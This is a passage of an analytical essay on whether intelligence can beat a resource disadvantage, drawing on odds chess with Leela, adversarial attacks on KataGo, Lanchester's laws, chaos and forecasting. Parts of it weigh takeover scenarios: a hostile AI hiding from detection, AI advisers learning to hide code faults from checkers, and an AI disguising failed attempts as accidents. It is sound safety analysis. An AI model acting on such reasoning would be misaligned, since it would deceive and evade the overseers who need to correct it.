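Stockfish was a poor test of how far skill can overcome a material disadvantage. It chooses moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it has little basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one. It therefore let titotal trade pieces, which a human grandmaster giving queen odds to an amateur would avoid.

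Volunteers around Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, have built versions of it for odds games. The ordinary program played these badly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), its neural network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and neglected the weaknesses their absence left. A setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker, helped a good deal, and special training helped more. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and a fellow developer describe the training. Leela starts with a piece missing and plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games against networks that imitate human players. The two never change sides, so the new network learns how to play from behind with one colour and how people play with the other.

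A second improvement concerns the search, the part of the program that looks ahead. An ordinary search improves its play for both sides as it goes deeper. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes what this did to Leela at queen odds, measured by the percentage of games it won against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
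| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

Looking further ahead helped the ordinary search up to a point. Beyond that, the search found the opponent's correct reply to each of its traps, so it stopped setting them. Joshi's method studies the opponent's options only until it has visited them a set number of times. It then fixes the proportions in which the opponent chooses each move and draws later moves at random from them, while continuing to improve its own moves. The search therefore allows for the opponent's mistakes however long it runs. Joshi reports that the change raised the bots' rating by about 150 points against people online.

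When both methods searched 20,000 positions per move, the ordinary search won only a third as often as the other, although it was the better guide to perfect play. This makes titotal's result weaker evidence about the limits of intelligence than it seemed, because Stockfish, though very strong, was looking for perfect play rather than the best way to beat a person.

### Leela against masters and grandmasters

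By December 2025, the odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess. The table gives Leela's score in some of the better-documented contests. In each of them Leela itself moved within seconds.

| Opponents | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana, world number two | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5 of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14 of 16 |
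| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5 of 14 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 44.5 of 59 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14 of 34 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 3.5 of 8 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22 of 31 |

Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost a fourteen-game match to the chess engine Leela, although Leela started each game without one of its rooks and he had White in eight of them. Restrepo's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* quotes Kaufman's report that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. A bullet match in which Leela started without its queen was tied.

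Benjamin, a three-time United States champion aged 60, did better with more time. In practice games against Leela at the same knight odds, with 10 minutes a game, he lost 62, drew 14 and won one (Kaufman, 2024, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In the match itself, in January 2025, he had about seven times as long to think. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five, according to the account quoted by Blass under the same title. After the first day the developers let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman allowed that the improvement might be a coincidence.

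The Jerusalem games of 29 November 2025 are the best test at a slow pace. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds against players whose ratings averaged 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. Prize money gave the players a reason to try. Twelve of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low.

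All the human winners in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as Lichess calculates it using Stockfish, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so anyone who starts a rook up and stays well ahead will get a high score almost automatically. The losers' scores are more informative, because these players lost the advantage of an extra rook despite playing at a level that would have been respectable in an ordinary game.

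In early 2026 Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match against the chess engine Leela, which would give up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, against International Masters and one grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, but several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, had a losing record on his first day but finished 20 to 14 ahead. The next best score at that pace was a 25 to 32 loss. Another challenge, with Leela missing both knights, opened on 21 March 2026, and Kaufman expected that it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength to win.

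### How a worse position wins

Leela can't force a win from a rook or a queen down, and according to a member of a computer chess forum, it can't even draw unless the human makes a mistake. Everything it does is meant to make mistakes more likely. It avoids trades, keeps the position blocked or chaotic, and sometimes gives up still more material to get its remaining pieces onto good squares. In Jerusalem, the humans who won found ways to simplify the position. Those who lost overlooked something deep in a complicated position, which brought Leela close to equality, and then lost through a series of smaller errors, rarely through an obvious blunder.

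Prolonging the game helps the side that is behind because it gives the opponent more chances to err. Suppose a human with a winning position has a 2 percent chance on each move of making an error that gives up the win. The chance of avoiding such an error is about 55 percent over 30 moves, but only 24 percent over 70. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players generally needed more than 70 moves to beat Leela. Real errors are not independent, and players can recover from some of them, but a longer game still makes a serious error more likely.

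The same calculation suggests why thinking time matters so much. If a slower pace halves the error rate to 1 percent, the chance of surviving 70 moves doubles to 49 percent. Benjamin agreed to an hour a game instead of the planned 90 minutes because he thought that, when playing a knight up, he mostly needed to check that he had overlooked nothing. Many moves win, so he did not need to look for the best one.

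At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem, a drop of about 600 points. Leela played fast in both, so only the humans had extra time in the classical games. According to Leela Chess Zero, people's play normally improves by about 500 points between these two speeds. Most of the drop is therefore the ordinary benefit of thinking longer, and only the remaining 100 points would be peculiar to odds games. Those 100 points could also be luck, because with 59 games in one sample and 31 in the other, the difference has a standard error of roughly 70 points from chance alone. The two groups of opponents were also very different.

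Leela's advantage also shrinks as it loses pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post by an AI safety writer named Gillen, graphs the bot's online results. One reader of the post, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it had neither bishops nor knights. He reasoned that superhuman search helps much more when there are many moves to choose from. Once Leela was down to a rook and king, he could check each of its few possible moves himself. Hoel's king-and-pawns example is right in this respect, because skill works by choosing among options and a large enough handicap removes them.

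But the handicap has to be much larger than Hoel's second premise suggests. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, a human would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. Very few chess players ever reach either rating.

### How far to trust the figures

Most of these match reports come from Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers. He also maintains their opening library, tunes their settings and chooses which new versions to use, and he says he wants to increase interest in them. Anyone can check the scores on Lichess. Kaufman has more influence over the match conditions, and most of the striking results come from blitz.

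In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz and bullet games prove nothing, because people make silly errors at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman answered that few titled players would play such games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect when people have time to consult a computer. He accepted that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time controls. The Benjamin and Jerusalem matches partly meet Whittington's demand. Leela's performance in them was much less overwhelming, but still far better than titotal's experiment suggested it would be.

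The large online samples may overstate Leela's strength for other reasons. Gillen found that he won somewhat more often than the data predicted for a player of his strength. He suggested that people who begin to win consistently get bored and stop, or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. He also suggested that Leela's almost instant replies tempt opponents to hurry. A reader added that people resign early because the games don't affect their ratings and they can always get a rematch. Gillen guessed that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. Results from first encounters also overstate Leela's strength against practiced opponents. One strong blitz player lost his first few games at queen odds but had passed 50 percent after some 70 games.

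### A superhuman player with a blind spot

The stronger player can also lose without any handicap. The best programs for the board game Go have been far beyond human champions for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet the attacking program is bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it.

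The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, although people learn to see it easily. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of the time. Human experts studied the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without computer help.

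Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Here the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's general strength at Go didn't protect it against an opponent that exploited one particular weakness.

Acquiring that knowledge took substantial resources. The researchers could run a copy of KataGo, ask it for its move in any position, and train against it with up to 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The copy also never learned from its defeats, so it hardly counted as opposition under the definition used here, which requires opponents to adapt.

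Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined what happens when the defender does adapt. They tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring position to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining the attacker won 92 percent of games against it. Another retrained attacker won 56 percent against the strongest version of May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move.
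- The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker beat the last defender in 90 percent of games, falling to 42 percent when the defender searched very deeply. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. It fell for ring attacks as well.

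The repairs made attacks harder, particularly against a defender that searched deeply. Over the nine rounds, the side that had adapted last tended to win. Each new defender soon beat the previous attacker more than 95 percent of the time, but the next attacker usually found a variation of the attack that worked.

The Leela bots and the attack on KataGo both look ahead using a model of what their particular opponent will do, instead of what an ideal opponent would do. One of the developers who generated Leela's training games has suggested borrowing the search method from the KataGo attack. In a contest between people and an AI, either side could try to model the other this way. People could test copies of the AI at leisure, provided they had the right version and the AI wasn't changing. An AI could learn from the enormous record of human mistakes, and nobody can retrain the human population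 in a few weeks to stop making them.

### Ten against one

Chess pieces fight one at a time, unlike soldiers in most battles. In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two equations for how a force's size and quality trade off in war, and they give very different results.

The first, the **square law**, describes modern fighting in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on each side, and let *a* and *b* be their quality, meaning the rate at which one fighter puts enemies out of action. Each side then loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

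d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of fighter quality and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and takes longer to destroy. A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs fighters 100 times as good to be evenly matched.

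The second, the **linear law**, describes a series of duels, such as hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass where only a few people can reach the enemy at once. Here *aA* − *bB* stays constant, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times the quality.

If 100 fighters face 1,000, and each of the 100 is worth 64 of the others, which side wins depends on how they fight. Under the square law, the larger army kills all 100 and has 600 left. Under the linear law, the smaller army wins and has about 84 left.

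A commander can sometimes choose between these situations. If the 1,000 are spread evenly over ten camps, the 100 may be able to attack one camp at a time before the others arrive. Each fight still follows the square law, but the smaller force now needs a quality advantage of just over 10 instead of 100. Intelligence can therefore help both by making each fighter better and by arranging which enemies they face at once. The second is probably more important, because cleverness alone seems unlikely to make a soldier 100 times as deadly, while commanders have long found ways to catch an enemy divided. Arnault did this in business when he exploited the feud inside LVMH.

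The model leaves out the larger side's ability to refuse to be caught this way. It also assumes that quality stays fixed, everyone fights to the end, no reinforcements arrive and nobody changes sides. Analysts have had mixed results fitting the equations to real battles. The equations are most useful for showing that there is no single answer to how much better the smaller side would have to be. They also show that the square law would favour an AI that could run enough copies of itself and give them something to fight with.

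### Where the games stop resembling conflict

Chess and Go have fixed rules, which prevent Leela from distracting its opponent and the opponent from unplugging Leela. The odds matches also forbid the most obvious human countermeasure, using another chess program. A player who was a rook up and let Stockfish choose the moves would almost certainly beat Leela every time, however little chess they knew. Titotal similarly argues that people working with a weaker AI that they control might defeat a stronger one that they don't. This would fail if the weaker AI were not really on their side.

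Neither player in these games can recruit allies or persuade enemy pieces to change sides. In contrast, most of the army that took Tenochtitlan was native, and Cortés had recruited it after he landed. Titotal expects that defection, secrecy and new technology would all favour the more intelligent party in a real conflict. But the imbalance in resources could also be far worse than a missing queen. An AI caught early might still depend on its opponents for electricity and computers, and titotal doubts that its intelligence could save it from a missile aimed at its server farm.

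Chess players also can't enlarge their forces, except by promoting a pawn. Players of strategy games with an economy can, and one of titotal's readers pointed out that the computer opponents in such games often receive large extra resources at the hardest settings. Human players reliably beat them anyway. This is evidence against Hoel's third premise, from the same kind of game he used to support it. A more capable player can grow faster even from a small stock of resources, but catching up takes time. A side that starts with a tenth of its opponent's resources and grows by 20 percent a year, against the opponent's 10 percent, needs about 26 years to catch up. Until then, the side with more resources can end the contest by attacking, if it knows that it is in one.

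Chess and Go players can see everything their opponent does, because the whole board is visible to both, but people might not know what a hostile AI is doing. Titotal's argument covers the case in which people discover the AI early. Another reader objected that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence, so a superintelligence would stay hidden until it had secured victory. However, an AI that avoided every action likely to attract attention would acquire money, machines and allies more slowly, and each of them would give people something to notice. How long it could keep growing unnoticed would depend on how closely people were watching as well as on its intelligence.

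## Foresight against opponents who respond

An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to foresee which of its actions people would notice and, if they discovered it anyway, how they would respond. Leela could see the whole board and knew every move its opponent could make. But in a war or a business struggle, accidents upset plans, much of the information is wrong, and opponents hide what they are doing or lie about it. Superior planning must be worth less under those conditions, though people disagree about how much less.

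### Friction

The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word **friction** for what goes wrong when armies carry out their plans. Reports prove false, soldiers and machines break down, the enemy fights back, and people on one's own side don't do what they should. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus complains that stories about an AI takeover apply friction only to humans. The AI in these stories bribes, blackmails and deceives people worldwide, and few of them cheat it or bungle their part.

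Elkus compares this with Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and relied on his secret services to tell him who would collaborate and who would fight. Informants told the spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for their senior officers, and the officers for Putin. Nobody had the power to contradict him. He commanded a large state, far more than an AI on a server would start with, and still badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would resist.

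A cleverer leader might have distrusted reports from people who feared him, and an AI that could read the original messages would depend less on summaries. But the AI would need human accomplices for physical work, and they would have their own reasons to lie, such as getting paid for work they hadn't done. Elkus points out that people already fool automated systems for money. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to raise the prices set by the companies' software, and fraudsters generate so many fake clicks and users that much of the data an AI might learn from is false.

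The AI's opponents would suffer from friction too. Elkus cites American health authorities' failure to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that an enormous capacity to process information doesn't bring control over a population. Governments would need the same kind of public cooperation to contain a hostile AI. Elkus accepts that none of his objections decisively refutes the takeover stories.

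### Errors that double

A smarter planner might reduce friction of this kind, but chaos theory suggests that some uncertainty would remain. In a **chaotic** system, small errors in our knowledge of the present grow exponentially, eventually making the forecast useless.

Suppose an error doubles at every step. If *e* is the initial error and *E* the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, the forecast lasts for

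log₂(*E*/*e*)

steps. Someone who measures an object's position to within a millimetre, and needs to know it to within a metre, can forecast about 10 steps ahead. An instrument a thousand times better extends this to 20 steps, and one a million times better to 30. Each thousandfold improvement buys only about 10 more steps.

Heninger (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round disk on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become the size of a disk. If someone could measure the ball's position to a thousandth of an atom's width, they could predict its path for about four more bounces.

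Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some skills have a low ceiling, which even an unlimited intelligence couldn't pass. Their main example is the weather. Simulations of the atmosphere have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about 10 days their forecasts are less accurate than the historical average for the place and season. A superintelligence could still be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often storms occur, unless those statistics change unpredictably.

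AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that parts of the human brain are chaotic, which would make people harder for an AI to manipulate. According to the paper, where neurons behave chaotically, even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could escape by saying one odd sentence to its operator and setting off a long chain of events. It is a weak argument against manipulation in general. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed many people's opinions by giving them a lot of factual claims, which did not require simulating anyone's brain.

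### Steering instead of forecasting

A planner who can keep correcting course doesn't need to see far ahead. In the example of the doubling error, an initial error of a millimetre grows to more than 1,000 kilometres after 30 steps if the planner never corrects it. If the planner measures again and corrects back to a millimetre after every third step, the error never exceeds 8 millimetres, so a forecast of three steps is enough for a journey of any length.

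Good pinball players rely on this. They trap the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and keep it away from the disks as much as they can. On the forum LessWrong, where Heninger's article was titled *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they tire. Another argues that speed, accurate prediction and the power to intervene can substitute for one another. For example, the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds, but simple control systems hold it in place because they react very fast.

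*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the related example of the double pendulum, a standard chaotic system that rapid vibration can keep upright. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who carry out long projects in the same unpredictable world. Chaos would therefore limit an AI decisively only if people had already found nearly all the regularities that can be exploited.

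The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a decision-maker who receives new forecasts each period and can adjust to them. Large, sudden adjustments cost disproportionately more than gradual ones. They found that accurate short-run forecasts could be much more valuable than accurate long-run ones, even when adjusting was expensive and the distant future was very uncertain.

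Fallback plans help in a similar way. A plan with ten steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time works about 35 percent of the time. If every step has an independent backup that is just as good, the plan works about 90 percent of the time. As a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* remarked, a capable planner would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

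These replies refute the claim that unpredictability makes intelligence useless. They are less convincing about contests, because a pendulum, unlike an opponent, doesn't try to escape control. Steering also needs equipment that is already in place, such as the magnets around the plasma. An AI with few resources could intervene only weakly, and would have to compensate with speed or foresight.

### Human leaders with AI advisers

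The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use the limits of prediction differently. They assume, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that plans for years ahead and has goals hostile to humanity. Its opponents, they argue, would be people equipped with other AI systems, including very powerful ones that pursue only short-term goals.

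Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits soon after it arrives. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification all count. Finding a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade doesn't, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser has to explain how its proposal will improve something the executive can measure, such as market share. In the second, the AI chief executive may follow a strategy that only makes sense after a huge number of moves and countermoves, so the board has to trust it blindly.

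Barak and Edelman argue that the all-AI firm would have little or no advantage. Greater forecasting skill helps most with events at middle distances, because anyone can predict very near events, and beyond some horizon even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. If strategy depends mostly on events beyond that horizon, superhuman planning adds little to it, and both firms can use superhuman engineering. They conclude that humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than all others in several key fields.

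Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish conscription scores, where the average is 5. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0 and lawyers 6.8, while heads of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They infer that jobs with longer horizons need less cognitive skill. But lawyers scored only 0.1 higher than heads of large firms, and medical schools choose their students largely for academic ability. Scores among the executives also point the other way, rising from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, where the job presumably takes more long-range planning. In the discussion on LessWrong, one of the two agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point. He added that even if executives did benefit from greater intelligence, AI advisers might supply it.

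In the same discussion, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the essay misapplied chaos theory. The standard results concern systems that stay within bounds and settle into a fixed statistical pattern. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling, so a planner can know that more money and better machines will be useful in ten years without knowing what the world will look like then. Barak answered that simple rules capture the predictable part of the long run best, because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. Both may be right. If so, everyone can see that acquiring resources is a good strategy, and the winner will be whoever carries it out better from month to month. That would favour the side with better short-term abilities, so people have a reason to make sure they have those abilities.

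AI Impacts accepts that returns to intelligence diminish in chaotic settings. But it doubts that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because good rules of thumb are hard to discover and apply. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap in strategic skill would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

The most serious objection is that the advisers might not be loyal. A critic on LessWrong described how a company might train an AI to write software by rewarding good results in the software's first hour of use. The AI might learn to hide faults from whoever checks the code. If the company discovers the faults months later and penalises them, the AI may learn to hide only faults that nobody will ever discover. It then has to think about the distant future, although the company wanted a short-term tool. If many systems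 went wrong this way, they might have more in common with the hostile AI than with their owners, and the contest would no longer be between two well-equipped sides. Edelman's main reply was that hiding faults so reliably would be very difficult, and that companies would have strong reasons to act on the ones they found.

Speed is another problem for Barak and Edelman. If quick reactions can replace foresight, as the pinball and plasma examples suggest, the delay while a human executive understands and approves each decision could hurt the mixed firm more than any weakness in its long-range planning. But the executive might also help the firm win allies. One reader thought that people would trust a human with AI advisers more than an AI acting alone.

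Kokotajlo asked Barak whether he was predicting that AIs in 2026, for example, would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods. Barak replied that such an AI would work in small steps, each making progress a human could understand, as a self-driving car would cross America by driving from one point to the next. Agents in 2026 do work unaided for hours, but Barak and Edelman had years in mind, and the main dispute is whether skill at tasks that take hours extends to tasks that take years.

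### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting world events is a more direct test of how far foresight can improve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term **superforecasters** for the small group of people who are consistently best at estimating the probability of such events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Over these periods, skill seems to extend foresight much more than it does with the weather.

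In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread and be controlled much like earlier technologies, predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple software. They reasoned that most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves, so good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

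AI forecasters improved quickly over the following year. Most are ordinary language models inside a program that leads them through a research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of one built by FutureSearch. Asked whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, the forecaster read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7 percent after five minutes.

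| 2026 | Test | Human comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus | Metaculus users and selected professionals | Humans ahead |
| Spring | Metaculus Cup | Tournament entrants | An AI from the company Preseen came third |
| July | ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | No statistically detectable difference |
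| September | Metaculus Cup | Tournament entrants | AIs came first, second and fifth |

When it launched FutureEval, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

The September tournament had hundreds of entrants. They estimated, among other things, whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who hadn't been on a particular ship, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. This rewards quick updating, so the AIs may owe part of their success to constant attention. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his program.

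The AIs' main strength appears to be the amount they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A year earlier, he thought AI couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He now thinks it is close, but notes that the tournaments aren't strict head-to-head tests. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the best in the world.

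The results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction without refuting it. AI has matched superforecasters on one broad set of questions and beaten a mixed field in one season, but nobody has yet shown that it clearly outperforms a trained human team with tools on geopolitical questions alone. One would expect similar scores if people and AI were both near the same limit on forecasting accuracy, but equally if a steadily improving AI were just passing the human level, as happened in chess. If AI scores keep rising over the next few years while the questions stay equally hard, the limit is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

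The tournaments also provide little evidence about longer-term forecasting, because the September questions ran for about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

### Forecasting an adversary

An adversary has a reason to make forecasts of its behaviour wrong, whereas nobody moves the price of oil for that purpose. Forecasting tournaments barely test how well people predict such an adversary. Some of their questions involve governments in conflict, but the forecaster is a bystander whose predictions those governments can ignore.

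Someone planning a contest also needs to predict how the other side would respond to each possible move. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers there thought in 2026 that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at them. The Institute has turned to Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible in a real war.

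People would have trouble forecasting an AI opponent, too. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI advances. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. People who relied on such estimates would probably prepare for a weaker AI than the one they faced.

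AI forecasters depend heavily on published information, and an adversary can publish false information. Reading quickly helps them catch a lie that conflicts with other sources, but not one that an opponent has planted consistently in all of them. People could also present an AI they distrust with false opportunities to see whether it took them, and the AI would then have to treat every real opportunity as a possible trap.

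The weaker side can also defend itself by choosing at random. Suppose a defender has one team to guard two sites, and an attacker can raid only one of them. A successful raid gains the attacker 3 at the first site and 1 at the second, and a raid on a guarded site gains nothing. Each night the defender draws lots, with a three in four chance of guarding the first site and a one in four chance of guarding the second. A raid on the first site then gains a quarter of 3 on average, and a raid on the second gains three quarters of 1, so both average 0.75. Greater intelligence cannot raise that average, because the attacker cannot predict a random draw by reasoning. Even if the attacker learned the result of every draw in advance, the defender could limit the loss to 1 by always guarding the first site.

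In practice people rarely draw lots. They think they are choosing at random but follow habits that a patient observer could learn. The calculation also assumes that the defender knows about every site. An attacker who finds a third site doesn't need to predict where the team will be, just as the program that beat KataGo didn't need to be good at Go. Against a careful opponent, intelligence may therefore be more useful for finding options the opponent hasn't thought of than for guessing which known option they will choose.

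## Persistence: continuing after failure

Raiders who can't predict which site the guards will protect can still come back the next night. If one raid in 20 succeeds and nobody ever catches them, they will eventually get in. The value of persistence depends mostly on what happens to them after a failed raid.

### One success is enough

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All of *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

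1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a roughly even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and about a 92 percent chance within 50. An agent with a 92 percent chance per attempt who could try only once would do no better than the first agent does with 50 attempts.

When Titotal played chess against Stockfish with an extra rook, for example, he won only about 2 percent of the time, but nothing stopped him from starting another game, so he eventually got a win. The reader who told Hoel that a conqueror needs to succeed only once was also relying on repeated attempts to make up for a low chance of success.

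### When a failure can be final

A conqueror's victims don't set up the pieces again. After a failed attempt they may catch the agent, destroy its resources or close off the route it used. Let *q* be the chance that a failure ends the whole campaign. The agent either succeeds now, or fails, survives and is back where it started, so its total chance *P* satisfies

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*P*

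which gives

*P* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

With *p* at 5 percent and *q* at 20 percent, the total chance of success is about 21 percent. The agent is willing to go on forever, but on average it gets only about four attempts. Increasing *p* to 20 percent raises that chance to about 56 percent.

| Chance of success per attempt | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
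| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 67% |

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = (1/*q*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Persistence multiplies the odds of success on a single attempt by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that a failure ends the campaign. If opponents end the campaign after only 1 in 100 failures, the multiplier is 100, and a poor agent that keeps trying can do better than a good one that stops. If every failure is final, the multiplier is 1 and willingness to try again makes no difference. An agent that succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts has a better than even chance overall only if its opponents end the campaign after fewer than about 1 in 19 failures.

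Persistence can therefore replace ability when failures do the agent little harm and opponents are slow to respond, but not when *p* is zero or the first failure gives the agent away. Ability also affects *q*, because a skilled agent can choose attempts that will look like accidents if they fail, or that nobody will notice. In a long contest, this may be a more important use of intelligence than raising the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

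Making all the attempts at once keeps opponents from responding between them. Fifty agents that each try once at the same moment have the 92 percent chance of success given by the first formula, however quickly the defenders respond afterwards. This would be easier for copies of an AI than for 50 people. But simultaneous attempts are harder to hide than a single one, and the copies are likely to fail in the same way.

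### Failures that go together, and sides that learn

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often badly wrong. Suppose a method works only against targets with a particular weakness, and there is an even chance that this target has it. If it does, each attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time. The first attempt still has a 5 percent chance of success, but 50 attempts now give about a 50 percent chance instead of the 92 percent expected under independence, because half the time the method cannot work. After 20 failures, there is only about an 11 percent chance that the weakness exists. An agent that continues with the same method at that point is being stubborn and would do better to look for a new one.

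The agent may also get better with practice. If its chance of success on each attempt starts at 5 percent and rises by five percentage points after every failure, its total chance of success against opponents with a *q* of 20 percent is about 45 percent, compared with 21 percent if it doesn't improve.

Opponents also learn from failed attempts, even when they don't catch anyone. Suppose an agent can keep trying forever, but the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve its chance on the next attempt. If its chances are 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, it has less than a 10 percent chance of ever succeeding. If the defenders learn more slowly, so that the chance on the *n*th attempt is 5 percent divided by *n*, the agent is certain to succeed eventually, but it needs more than half a million attempts to have an even chance.

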